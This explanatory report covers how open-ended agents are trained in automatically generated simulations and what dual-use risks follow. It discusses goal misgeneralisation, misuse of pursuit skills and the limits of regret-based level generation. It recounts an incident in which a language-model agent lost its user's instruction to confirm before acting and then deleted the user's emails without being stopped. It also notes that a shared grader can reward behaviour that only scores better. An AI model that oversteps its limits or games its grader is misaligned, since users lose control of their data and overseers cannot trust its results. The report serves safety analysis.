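# Dual-use risks of open-ended agents trained in automatically generated simulated environments

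## What are open-ended agents, and in what sense are they dual-use?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a program that plays a video game, the controller of a walking robot, or software that operates someone's computer. Open-ended agents are trained on a continuing supply of new challenges instead of one fixed task, and some keep learning after release. Much of this training happens in simulation, because software can generate millions of simulated worlds and falls there don't damage real robots. Developers want the training to produce broad skills, such as moving through unfamiliar spaces, handling objects, finding things, and coping with opponents. These skills are dual-use, meaning they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends.

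### Learning by trial and error

A maze game illustrates most of the vocabulary. It is one of 16 simple video games for training and testing agents that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues released in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The agent is a mouse that has to find the only piece of cheese in a maze. The environment is the simulated world and its rules, such as that walls block the way and the round ends when the mouse reaches the cheese. A level is one particular maze, anywhere from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares. An environment generator is software that produces levels, in this case mazes, without a person designing each one.

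At every step, the mouse receives a 64-by-64-pixel picture of the maze and takes one of five actions. Its policy is the rule that turns the picture into an action. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a mouse whose policy is a neural network with 3.5 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. A reward function scores the behaviour during training, and this mouse got ten points for reaching the cheese.

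Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error on such a score, without instructions about which moves to make. The parameters start out random, so at first the mouse wanders and reaches the cheese only by luck. The learning algorithm then adjusts the parameters so that the moves that led there become a little more likely in similar positions. Cobbe and colleagues ran this loop for 200 million steps per game, which took about 24 hours on a graphics processor.

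Discounting favors speed because it shrinks a reward slightly for every step it takes to arrive. By the arithmetic in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 counts as 0.99^15 ≈ 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.99^17 ≈ 0.84 after 17. A shorter route therefore scores higher, and the best possible policy takes a shortest path to the cheese. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) notes this for a later version of the same game. That version gives one point for the cheese instead of ten, but the best policy is the same because multiplying every policy's score by the same positive number doesn't change their ranking.

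After release, an agent's goal, in the sense that matters, is whatever outcome its behaviour reliably brings about across many situations. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) states that the reward signal defines the agent's goal, which is right as a description of what the designers asked for. But the reward function is a training tool, and once training is over, the mouse's network turns pictures into moves without using a score. Observers therefore have to infer the learned goal from what the agent does or, with much more work, from the network's inner workings, as Mini and colleagues tried to do. The learned goal can differ from the intended one without any sign of it during training.

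Variety in the levels matters because an agent trained on a single maze could score perfectly by memorising one route. To measure how much variety prevents this, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on levels outside the set. In almost every game, agents trained on small sets did much better on familiar levels than on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In another experiment, agents trained on levels in a fixed order mastered the first several and seemed to be making progress, but randomising the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Designing 10,000 mazes by hand is impractical, so broad skill in RL agents has come to depend on automatic generation.

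### What makes a system open-ended

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) defines an open-ended system as one that produces a series of items that are both novel and learnable to an observer. Generating a large number of mazes is not enough to meet this definition. The items can be of any kind, such as aircraft designs, game levels, or successive versions of a policy, and the observer tries to predict later items from earlier ones. Novelty means that if the observer stopped learning at any point, then for every future item there would be an even later one that it predicted less well. Learnability means that the more of the series the observer has studied, the better it predicts later items.

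Hughes and colleagues illustrate novelty and learnability with a television. A set showing random static is learnable, but once the observer has worked out that the dots are uniformly random, later frames are no harder to predict than the present one, so the static is no longer novel. If someone keeps switching the set to arbitrary channels, it becomes novel again, but past channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so it isn't learnable.

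Like the static, a maze generator with fixed rules is not open-ended. Every maze may be different, but an observer who has learned the rules will find the millionth no more surprising than the thousandth. Hughes and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue that language models trained on a fixed body of text are not open-ended. An open-ended process needs rules that change, for instance so that new levels target what the agent cannot yet do.

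Under this definition, whether a system is open-ended also depends on who is observing it and for how long. A stream of new aircraft designs may be open-ended to an engineering student, but a being that already knew all of aeronautics would find nothing new in it. The time span matters for AdA, an agent that Google DeepMind trained in a 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants. Hughes and colleagues estimate that a person trying to predict what successive versions of AdA could do would keep being surprised for about a month of training. After that, novelty levels off because neither the range of tasks nor the agent's network is rich enough to sustain it. Some other definitions are modelled on biological evolution, and others on search without an end goal. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) reviews several definitions and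 adopts this one.

In AdA's case the series consists of versions of an agent, so it is the training process that is open-ended. DeepMind's earlier paper *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) describes such a process in XLand, a simulated 3D playground. Software combines games, terrains and other players into tasks, and keeps adjusting the tasks so that they are neither too hard nor too easy for the agent at that moment. Each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks. DeepMind then tested a finished policy, with fixed parameters, on games it had kept out of training.

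A fixed policy can appear to learn. On unfamiliar tasks, the XLand agents often tried one thing after another until they reached a rewarding state. They had learned to do this during training, and their parameters did not change as they experimented.

An agent that keeps learning after release is different, because its policy changes after testing. Sheth and colleagues therefore treat safety as a property that must hold over time, which a single check before release cannot establish. They also point out that many current systems fall between static and fully open-ended. For example, a language-model agent with a long-term memory can change its behaviour from week to week while its parameters stay fixed. The maze mouse and the XLand agents are at the static end, no matter how open-ended XLand's training was.

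### Two meanings of dual-use

According to *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026), the US Office of Technology Assessment coined the term "dual-use" in the 1990s for technologies that underlay weapons of mass destruction but also had civilian and peaceful uses. Usage has since loosened, and *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) found no standard definition for AI. It found two conflicting definitions outside AI: goods with both commercial and military applications, and any technology that can do good or harm. The second definition suits agents better because a skill such as route-finding is neither a civilian nor a military product. For example, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) notes that the capabilities a drone needs to deliver packages autonomously may differ little from those it needs to deliver explosives.

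Pursuit is a dual-use skill that simulated games can train directly. A pursuer has to keep a moving target in view, anticipate where it will reappear when it goes behind something, and pick a route that closes the distance. XLand includes a form of hide and seek in which each player's goal is to "see the opponent and make the opponent not see me", and DeepMind reports that its agents could play hide and seek without having met it in training. A drone with the same skill could follow a confused walker across a hillside until a rescue team arrives, or follow someone in hiding for people who mean to kill them. The XLand agents push coloured blocks around a toy world, however, and whether such a skill would transfer to a real drone would have to be tested separately.

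A person may use this skill to hurt somebody, and the same skill may lead the agent to cause harm that nobody intended, for example by crowding a frightened walker towards a cliff edge because training rewarded it for staying close.

Some writers use "dual use" only for deliberate misuse. *Thorny Roses* (2023), a paper on language technology, defines it as malicious reuse and explicitly excludes unintended secondary harms. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) likewise excludes accidents and incompetence from "misuse". The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the scientific evidence, makes a similar distinction. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*, the report separates malicious use from malfunction, where a system fails or operates outside its intended parameters.

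Separating the risks of what a system creates from the risks of what it does is sensible, but for agents it would be a mistake to study only the first. A dangerous chemical formula harms nobody until a person acts on it, whereas an agent acts on its own. Hughes and colleagues note that what open-ended systems create could become a source of dual-use dangers, and that the danger is greater when such a system acts immediately in an environment.

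### When a skill leads to harm

Suppose a rescue service flies a drone that learned pursuit in simulation, and the designers meant it to back off from anyone in danger of falling. Four things have to hold together before it drives a walker over an edge:

- The skill carries over from the simulator to the hillside. A drone that loses its target in the first gust of wind chases nobody.
- The intended goal or limit does not carry over, perhaps because no simulated level had a cliff in it.
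- The agent has access to something that matters, in this case the air around a living person.
- Nothing stops it in time, whether an operator at the controls or an automatic cut-off.

This particular harm requires all of these. A drone can also injure people by crashing, which takes no skill. Better flying should make crashes rarer, but it makes a drone that competently does the wrong thing more dangerous.

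*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a simulated mouse trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse could still find its way through the maze, but it went to that corner. Researchers call this failure, in which an agent keeps its skill but loses the intended goal, goal misgeneralisation. Here it harmed nobody, because the simulated maze contained nothing that anyone could lose.

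Sheth and colleagues describe an incident that met all four conditions, although the agent was a language-model program working on a real email account, not a game or robot agent. Its user had instructed it to confirm before acting. When its working memory filled up, the mechanism that condenses older text discarded that instruction. Still competent but without that limit, the agent carried on with its task and began deleting the user's emails, and the user could not stop it remotely.

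Multiplying small probabilities for the four conditions to get a very small one is valid only if the conditions are independent, and they probably are not. Owners tend to give more access to agents that have proved skilful, and a fast agent leaves less time for anyone to intervene. If the agent keeps learning, a condition that was absent at release may also be present months later.

In deliberate misuse, a person supplies the harmful goal, so the agent's own goal does not have to go astray. Misuse requires only that the agent's skill carries over, that the agent can reach something that matters, and that nobody stops it in time. Supplying the goal may take very little work. Unlike the mouse, whose destination is built into its parameters, each XLand agent receives its goal as a text description, so a user can give it a different goal within its range by writing a different description. A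 user could also train the agent further. DeepMind reported that after 30 minutes of focused training, its agents could adapt to a complex new task that agents starting from scratch could not learn at all.

Reducing the risk of accidents can leave the risk of misuse unchanged, or even increase it. An agent that reliably pursues whatever goal it is given is less likely to cause an accident, but it is also more useful to someone who intends harm. A limit built into the agent, such as no longer following a person who is trying to get away, would help in both cases, but only as long as the misuser cannot train it out. Restricted access and a working off-switch guard against accidents when a careful owner controls them, but in a case of misuse, the person who controls them may be the one who intends harm.

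## How are simulated training environments generated automatically?

A training exercise for an agent has two parts, and software can generate either one. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on more than 2,000 papers, calls them the environment and the task. The environment is the simulated world and its rules, and the task adds a reward function, a starting point and an ending. The same maze can therefore be used to train an agent to find the exit or to patrol the corridors, depending on which behavior is rewarded.

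Most generators vary only the environment, while people write the reward function. People also set the limits on what a generator can produce. For example, if nobody gave a rescue drone's generator a way to make cliffs, the drone will never encounter one in training, however many hillsides the generator produces.

### Random levels

Procedural generation builds levels from rules and random numbers. For a maze game, a programmer might write code that fills a grid with walls, opens a path through them, and places a piece of cheese on a free square as the goal. Each run starts from a number called a seed. Changing the seed produces a new maze, and testers can recreate a maze by reusing its seed. The programmer still decides how large a maze can be, what it can contain, and what earns points.

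Domain randomisation generates environments by randomly varying a simulator's settings. Developers list what might differ in use, such as friction, the weight of an object or the positions of obstacles, and give each setting a range. Before every round, the simulator draws new values from these ranges, and the agent trains in the resulting environment. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that has to pick objects out of a warehouse bin. Its developers may not know how the objects will lie, but they can easily have the simulator scatter and stack them at random.

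Random draws seldom produce structure, however. If the software puts an obstacle on each square of a grid one time in four, a particular wall 12 squares long appears about once in 17 million levels, so an agent that trains on random clutter may never see a proper corridor. A policy that does well on average can also do badly on a rare, difficult arrangement. Because the ranges stay fixed, the levels don't get harder as the agent improves. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) note in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that domain randomisation can compete with more sophisticated methods in simple environments but falls behind in more complex ones.

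### Terrains and walkers that develop together

A generator can do better by taking account of what agents can already do. An early example is POET, which Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, tried on a simulated two-legged walker in a flat, two-dimensional world. POET keeps a collection of terrains, each with its own walker, and repeats four steps:

1. It copies some of the terrains with small random changes, such as a wider gap or a taller stump.
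2. It discards new terrains that look too easy or too hard for the walkers it has.
3. It trains each walker on its own terrain, by trying random variations of the walker's neural network and moving towards those that score best.
4. From time to time it tries walkers on one another's terrains. If a visitor does better than the resident, the visitor takes over.

Minimal criterion coevolution, the method that inspired POET's discarding step, keeps a maze only if some current agent can already solve it. POET also keeps a terrain that no current walker can cross if one seems likely to learn to cross it with some practice. This allows POET to increase difficulty deliberately rather than rely on random drift.

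Wang and colleagues found that walkers failed to learn POET's hardest terrains when trained on them from scratch or along a direct path of gradually harder versions. Swapping walkers between terrains was essential, because a walker sometimes needed a skill that had developed on a seemingly unrelated terrain. This is good evidence that people would struggle to plan such a curriculum by hand, although it comes from a single, rather simple world.

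POET still needs a fair amount of human judgement. People chose the kinds of obstacle, the reward for walking, and the definitions of "too easy" and "too hard", which *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) gives as scores outside the range from 50 to 300. That range would be meaningless in another game. Dennis and colleagues also object that POET wastes computation by generating many terrains, testing every walker on each one, and discarding most of that work. Its successor paper, *Enhanced POET* (2020), acknowledges that the original had trouble balancing creativity with optimisation. POET produces a set of specialists, each fitted to one terrain, whereas a developer who wants a broadly skilled agent needs one policy for all of them.

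### Choosing levels by regret

Unsupervised environment design (UED) replaces the hand-set range with a measure that works in any game with a score. In the method of Dennis and colleagues, who introduced the term, developers supply an environment with some settings left open, such as the positions of the walls. An automatic process fills them in to suit the agent's current policy.

The usual measure is regret. Write θ for a level, π for the agent's policy, and U(π, θ) for the score that the policy gets on that level on average, with later rewards discounted. If π\* is the best possible policy for the level, then

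Regret(π, θ) = U(π\*, θ) − U(π, θ).

Training becomes a game between two players. One picks the level with the highest regret, and the other adjusts the policy to bring that regret down:

min over π, max over θ, of Regret(π, θ).

A policy that solves this problem has the smallest possible worst-case regret. Decision theorists call this rule minimax regret and use it when nobody knows how likely each situation is.

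This example uses three mazes with invented scores. An agent earns between 0.6 and 1 for reaching the cheese, depending on its speed, and 0 for failing. Its score is its average over many attempts.

| Level | Best possible score | Agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Wall with one gap | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Cheese walled in on all sides | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A process that maximises regret selects the wall with one gap, where the agent has most to gain. Domain randomisation would select each level a third of the time. A process that minimises the agent's score would select the walled-in cheese. The agent can learn nothing there, and regret is zero because even a perfect policy scores 0. Once practice has raised the agent's score on the level with the gap to 0.78, regret there is only 0.02, so the process has to find a harder level or return to the open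 room.

An unsolvable level has zero regret only if every policy gets the same score on it. If the game also gave 0.3 for getting close to the cheese, an agent that stayed at the start of the walled-in maze would have a regret of 0.3, and the process might keep sending it back there. Dennis and colleagues therefore state conditions under which minimax regret leads to a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible. At least one such policy must exist, and the gap between the worst success and the best failure must be larger than the spread of scores within either group. In the mazes above, the gap is 0.6 and the spread among successes is 0.4. A policy that always fails some solvable maze has a regret of at least 0.6 on it, while a policy that succeeds on every solvable maze never has a regret above 0.4, so minimising the highest regret selects the successful policy. If slow successes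 earned only 0.2, the guarantee would no longer apply.

### How PAIRED, PLR and ACCEL estimate regret

In most games nobody knows the best possible policy for each level, so nobody can calculate regret exactly. PAIRED, the algorithm that Dennis and colleagues proposed, uses a second agent as a stand-in for that best policy. It trains three neural networks together. One builds levels, and the other two, called the protagonist and the antagonist, play them. The protagonist is the only one of the three that the developers want.

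In the maze experiments, the builder first places the agent, then the goal, and then obstacles one at a time. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the finished level several times, and PAIRED estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score. If the antagonist's best score is 0.70 and the protagonist's average is 0.20, the estimate is 0.50. The builder and the antagonist receive this number as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. If the goal is sealed off, both agents score 0, so the builder's reward is also 0.

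PAIRED tends to generate the easiest levels that the protagonist fails. When quick solutions earn more, the antagonist scores higher on a short, simple level than on a long one, so the gap between its score and the protagonist's is larger. As the protagonist learns the simple levels, the builder has to move on to harder ones.

Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on mazes designed by people and not used in training. In one maze, Labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials. Agents whose levels came from a builder trained only to lower their score reached it in 10%, and agents trained with domain randomisation never did. In a harder maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the others never succeeded. In a separate test, the score-lowering builder could push on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. When the experimenters removed the limits on how hard it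 could push, the builder made the task impossible, and the robot's reward stayed at zero for the rest of training. PAIRED kept the task solvable without these limits.

The proof that PAIRED's protagonist ends up with a minimax-regret policy applies at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Monette and colleagues point out that training is not guaranteed to reach one, and consider it unlikely when neural networks play both sides. The builder is also hard to train because it makes dozens of placements before it receives a single score, which gives it little information about which placements mattered.

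Prioritised level replay (PLR) does not need a trained builder. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) explains that PLR picks out useful levels from a random generator. According to *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), a weighted random choice determines whether the agent tries a new level each round or replays one from a store of levels it has met before. PLR scores every level the agent plays, keeps those with high scores, and drops the rest when the store is full.

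The scores come from the agent's own mistakes in prediction. During training, many agents have a value function V, which estimates how much reward is still to come from a given situation. After each step the software computes

δ = r + γV(next situation) − V(present situation),

where r is the reward just received and γ is the discount factor. Suppose the estimate is 0.20 in front of the wall and rises to 0.70 when the agent happens to find the gap. With no reward yet and a discount factor of 0.99, δ is 0.99 × 0.70 − 0.20 ≈ 0.49. The first version, in *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020), counted errors in both directions, on the reasoning that a large error of either kind means there is something left to learn. A later score, positive value loss, counts only the stretches that went better than predicted. Another common one, maximum Monte Carlo, subtracts the predicted score from the best score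 the agent has ever had on the level.

PLR then chooses among the stored levels. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) sets out a rule that gives each level a weight of 1 divided by its rank. With three stored levels, the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, which in the simplest version gives probabilities of about 55%, 27% and 18%. The rule mixes in a second set of probabilities that favour levels the agent hasn't played for a long time, because their scores become outdated as the agent changes.

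PLR gains the same kind of guarantee at equilibrium as PAIRED if the agent learns only from stored levels and just tries out new ones. But Monette and colleagues observe that such methods usually work best in practice when the agent also learns from some unfiltered random levels. Developers may therefore give up the guarantee to get a better agent.

ACCEL, the method in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, combines PLR's store of levels with POET's idea of making small changes to existing ones. After the agent has trained on a stored level, ACCEL makes a few random edits, such as adding a wall or moving the goal. The agent then tries the edited level, and ACCEL keeps it if the agent's estimated regret on it is high. Starting from empty rooms, ACCEL soon produces intricate mazes that random placement would almost never create. The method assumes that a small edit changes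 the regret only a little, so levels similar to a useful one are likely to be useful too.

On test mazes of 51 by 51 squares, far larger than those in training, ACCEL agents succeeded 53% of the time and PLR agents 25%, while all the other methods failed. The successful agents roughly followed the left-hand rule, keeping to the wall on one side. This works in a maze whose walls all connect but fails if the goal is on an island in the middle. On POET's walking course, ACCEL produced terrains about as hard as POET's with less than 0.5% of the simulated steps, and trained one walker for all of them. However, ACCEL crossed only 12% of a varied set of extremely hard terrains, compared with 1% for PLR.

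### What the estimates miss

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) shows how regret estimates can overlook hard but solvable levels, using mazes with keys and locked doors. In most random mazes of this kind, the agent can ignore the key because an open path leads to the goal, but in a few, a locked door blocks the only path. True regret is high in those few, since a perfect agent would fetch the key. But an agent that has never done so has a best score of 0 and a predicted score near 0, so maximum Monte Carlo gives the level almost no priority, just as it does the level with the walled-in cheese. Positive value loss has a similar weakness, because an agent rarely does better than predicted on a level that defeats it. Both measures therefore favour levels that the agent already solves fairly often.

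An alternative called learnability does not depend on the best possible policy. If the agent solves a level with probability p, its learnability is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time and falls to 0.09 when it succeeds one time in ten. Measuring p takes many attempts on each level, and a level the agent has never solved still gets 0. Mead and colleagues propose a score based on how far the agent's results fall short of the best outcome predicted along the way, and report that it produced better agents with every UED method they tried. Because faulty predictions can make an impossible level look promising, they set the score to 0 for any level the agent has never solved. A solvable level can therefore get the same score as an impossible one until the agent happens to solve it.

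Regret can also stay high when there is nothing left to learn. Suppose the cheese is behind one of two identical doors and the agent has time to open only one. In either version of the level, a policy that happened to pick the right door would score 1, but no agent can average more than 0.5 across the two versions. A regret of 0.5 therefore remains no matter how long the agent trains. Monette and colleagues call this regret stagnation. A generator that ranks levels by regret would keep selecting such levels.

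The neglected levels are the greater safety concern. The generator may be able to produce a rare, difficult and dangerous situation that still hardly appears in training. All these methods also take the reward function as given. If it has no penalty for knocking a person over, a level full of people has no extra regret, so the search does not favour it.

### Tasks and rewards written by language models

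All the generators described so far choose values for settings that a person listed in advance. Language models can write program code, so they can add new kinds of objects, rules or rewards.

Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues introduced in 2023, automatically writes reward functions for training simulated robots. A language model receives the simulator's code and a short description of the task, then writes several candidate reward functions. The software trains an agent with each candidate and selects the one whose agent scores best on a human-written measure of success. The model then uses statistics from the training to write improved versions. On 83% of 29 tasks, Eureka's reward functions led to better results than ones written by human experts.

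People still have to define success, but this is often easier than designing the reward function. For example, it is simple to test whether a robot hand has turned a pen once, but a hand that starts with random movements would hardly ever pass. A useful reward function therefore also gives credit for intermediate steps, such as a secure grip. Experts usually find the right mix of rewards by trial and error, a process that Eureka automates.

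OMNI-EPIC, which Faldor, Zhang and colleagues presented in 2024, automates more of the process. A language model is given tasks that agents have mastered or failed, and proposes a new one in ordinary words. It then writes the code for the simulated world, including the reward function and the test for success. In a separate query, a language model judges whether the task is interestingly different from earlier ones, because it is easy to produce endless trivial variations, such as a bridge one centimetre longer each time. If the task passes, an agent trains on it, and the outcome goes into the archive for the next round.

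In this arrangement, language models influence everything from the task to the test of success. If the model misinterprets "carry the box across the bridge", its reward function and success test may contain the same error, and the archive then records a success even if the agent hasn't carried the box across. Running the code reveals crashes, but not whether the code matches the description.

Software tasks for language-model agents can be checked more reliably. SWE-smith, published by Yang, Lieret and colleagues in 2025, starts from working open-source programs that come with their own tests. It introduces bugs, some of them written by a language model, and keeps those that make at least one test fail. An agent then has to repair the program until the tests pass. SWE-smith produced about 50,000 tasks from 128 projects. Yang, Lieret and colleagues trained a model to imitate successful repairs,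 and the same tests can also be used to grade repairs in RL. The tests come from the program's original developers, so they don't depend on the judgement of the model that wrote the bug. However, a repair can pass every test and still break something that the developers didn't test.

### Learned world models

A world model is a neural network that predicts what happens after each action, and people can use it as a simulator without programming any rules. *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) describes a world model that Google DeepMind trained on a large collection of videos. A user supplies a picture, such as a robot in a forest. At each step the user or an agent presses a key, and the network predicts a compressed version of the next frame from the earlier frames and the key. A decoder turns the prediction into an image, and the new frame joins the earlier ones as input for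 the next step. The network learned from video that the arrow keys should move the robot and not the trees.

Genie 2 could keep a world consistent for up to a minute, but most examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds. In one outtake, a ghost appears in a garden although the player has done nothing. Its August 2025 successor, Genie 3, generates worlds from text descriptions and runs in real time at 24 frames per second. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report that these worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes and that the model's visual memory goes back about one minute. They explain that keeping a generated world stable is harder than generating a whole video at once because small errors accumulate from frame to frame.

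Genie 4 followed in October 2026. It generates sound as well as pictures, and users can change the weather or add characters while the simulation runs. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) describes how a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, splits a complicated event into smaller steps and monitors the scene to keep them on track. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* lists the remaining faults. Visual details can shift, and objects may not persist while out of sight. These problems grow in longer simulations, after several complex changes by the user, or when the user moves around a scene. Genie 4 also has difficulty simulating interactions between several independent agents, and it does not reproduce real places with perfect accuracy.

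The published durations are hard to reconcile. Gangwar gives up to two minutes of consistency for Genie 4 and calls that double Genie 3's limit, although DeepMind had claimed several minutes for Genie 3. DeepMind now lists about a minute of continuous interaction for Genie 4 on its page. The figures may refer to different versions or measure different things, such as image stability and maximum session length. In any case, the worlds are short. A minute at Genie 3's frame rate is 1,440 frames, while a single attempt at one of ACCEL's large test mazes could take more than 5,000 steps.

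Drift matters for training because an agent learns from whatever the simulator shows. If a person walks behind a tree and sometimes fails to come out, a pursuing agent may learn not to wait. A conventional simulator records where every object is, even when it is hidden, but Genie works from frames and has no such record.

A world model doesn't come with a reward. In a programmed maze, the software can check whether the mouse is on the same square as the cheese. Parker-Holder and Fruchter tested Genie 3 with SIMA, a DeepMind agent that follows written instructions in 3D games, and note that Genie 3 has no information about the agent's goal and only simulates what follows from each action. A person or another model has to look at the images and decide whether the agent achieved its goal, such as opening the right door.

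DeepMind is also exploring Genie 4 for robotics. In one demonstration, a language model plans a task and passes each step to Genie 4 as a caption while the scene unfolds. This can produce endless scenes of robots at work. But a caption that describes an outcome, such as an arm releasing a drop of liquid, may lead the simulator to show that outcome even if a real arm's motors couldn't produce it. To learn from its own mistakes, an agent needs a simulator that also shows its failures accurately.

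World models make environment generation available to far more people, because describing a simulated place can now be enough to create it. Google's *Project Genie* lets paying subscribers create and explore such worlds, and DeepMind has since added Genie 4 to Project Genie and to its own services for software developers.

### What people still decide

The table compares the main families of generator. Its last column names whatever decides that a generated level, task or reward is worth keeping.

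| Family | Who sets the task | Who sets the reward | Who checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural generation and domain randomisation | People write the rules and ranges; chance fills in each level | People | People, by testing the trained agent; usually nothing filters the levels by what the agent can do |
| POET | Random changes to earlier terrains, within limits set by people | People | A score range set by people |
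| PAIRED | A trained level builder, within limits set by people | People | A comparison between two agents' scores |
| PLR and ACCEL | A random generator; ACCEL also edits stored levels | People | An estimate based on the agent's own results and predictions |
| Eureka | People | A language model | A measure of success written by people |
| OMNI-EPIC | A language model | A language model | Language models, including a success test that one of them wrote |
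| SWE-smith | Software and language models, which add bugs to existing programs | The programs' existing tests, if developers use them for RL | The same tests, which must fail once the bug is in place |
| Genie world models | Whoever writes the prompt and gives the agent its instructions | Nobody, until developers add a grader | A person or a separate model that judges the pictures |

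## How far do skills learned in simulation carry over to new settings and real machines?

A generator can give an agent millions of levels to practise on, but the agent will eventually work somewhere that isn't one of them. There, its skills may fail harmlessly, fail dangerously or work. For example, a pursuit drone might fail to find its target and stay on the launch pad, take off and fly into a bystander, or keep up with the person it is following. Whether the last outcome is good depends on why the drone is following that person.

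An agent needs a working skill to cause harm in pursuit of a goal, such as driving a walker over a cliff edge, so evidence that skills transfer is also evidence about risk. A machine that is heavy or fast enough can also hurt someone when it fails, whatever its goal.

### From familiar games to new ones

DeepMind's XLand agents gave early evidence that training on generated tasks can produce skills that work on new ones. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes their test set, which had 1,678 combinations of game and world. DeepMind kept these games and worlds out of training. The agents played each combination with seven different co-players, making 11,746 tasks. The final agents earned some reward in 95% of the tasks. The rest were impossible, for example because the agent had to make an unwilling opponent hold an object.

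An agent counted as earning some reward if it spent even a single moment in a rewarding state. A stricter measure compared the agent's score on each task with a benchmark calculated from a collection of other trained agents. The final agents reached 112% of the benchmark on the median task and at least 82% on nine tasks out of ten. Because the benchmark was based on agents, these figures don't measure how XLand agents compare with people.

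Performance fell by about 65% when the team stopped fitting the tasks to the agent's current ability but kept the rest of the training. Further training also improved pursuit in a version of hide and seek that the agents had never practised. As seekers, fourth-generation agents searched for the other player and then stood still, without anticipating that the player was about to move out of view. Fifth-generation agents kept following, stayed right beside the other player and rarely lost sight of them.

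AdA, the successor that DeepMind presented in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), had to discover hidden rules. In one world, for instance, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both disappear and other objects appear. AdA got several attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world was reset between attempts but AdA's memory was not, so it could use what it had learned in earlier attempts even though its parameters stayed fixed. It solved unfamiliar tasks within minutes, about as quickly as trained human players. An agent's first attempt at a task in a safety test can therefore greatly understate what it will be able to do a few minutes later.

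The rules of AdA's world allow more than 10^40 tasks. DeepMind drew a large pool of them in advance, which may be what Hughes and colleagues meant by 25 billion variants. But all these tasks share the same simulated physics, simple shapes and controls, so moving to a different game is a harder test.

### SIMA 2 in unfamiliar worlds

SIMA 2 is a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini language model that plays video games by looking at the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. According to *SIMA 2* (2025), it trained in three research simulators and seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky, Valheim and Goat Simulator 3. Most of the training data came from people playing. The team then used reinforcement learning on tasks whose outcomes could be checked. SIMA 2 is good evidence that skills can transfer between very different worlds, but weaker evidence about training in automatically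 generated ones, because people designed most of the worlds and demonstrated most of the skills.

The team tested SIMA 2 in two games it had kept out of training, Minecraft and the Viking village-building game ASKA. In both, SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than the first SIMA's. In Minecraft it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for the first SIMA. People who had never played these games succeeded on their first attempts in about 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks and 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks. The team concludes that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a human beginner, but warns against comparing the numbers too closely, since people tended to fail because they ran out of time and the agent because it explored badly.

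Gemini's general knowledge alone doesn't explain SIMA 2's skills. Without training on game actions, the small Gemini model underlying SIMA 2 succeeded in only 3.2% of tasks in the training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro succeeded in 7.0%. After training only in games and research simulators, SIMA 2 could also find its way to requested places in photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3.

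SIMA 2 can then continue to learn without human demonstrations. One Gemini model sets a task that seems achievable in the current game situation, such as picking up some sticks. SIMA 2 attempts the task, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The team trains SIMA 2 on the scored attempts and repeats the process. The task-setting model can focus on whatever SIMA 2 does badly.

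In the game ASKA, SIMA 2 at first succeeded in fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of training, it passed the success threshold on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of experienced human players. The same Gemini-based grader produced both the training signal and these scores, so part of the improvement may come from behaviour that earns higher scores without being better. More convincing evidence comes from a separate test in which a person gave instructions. The retrained agent got much further through the game than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

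The team repeated the experiment in Genie 3, training SIMA 2 in urban scenes and testing it in natural ones. Scores on the urban tasks often rose by 25 points or more, and most scores in the natural scenes improved too. The tasks mainly involved navigation, such as walking to a red mushroom, but the results are direct evidence that practice in some generated worlds can improve performance in others.

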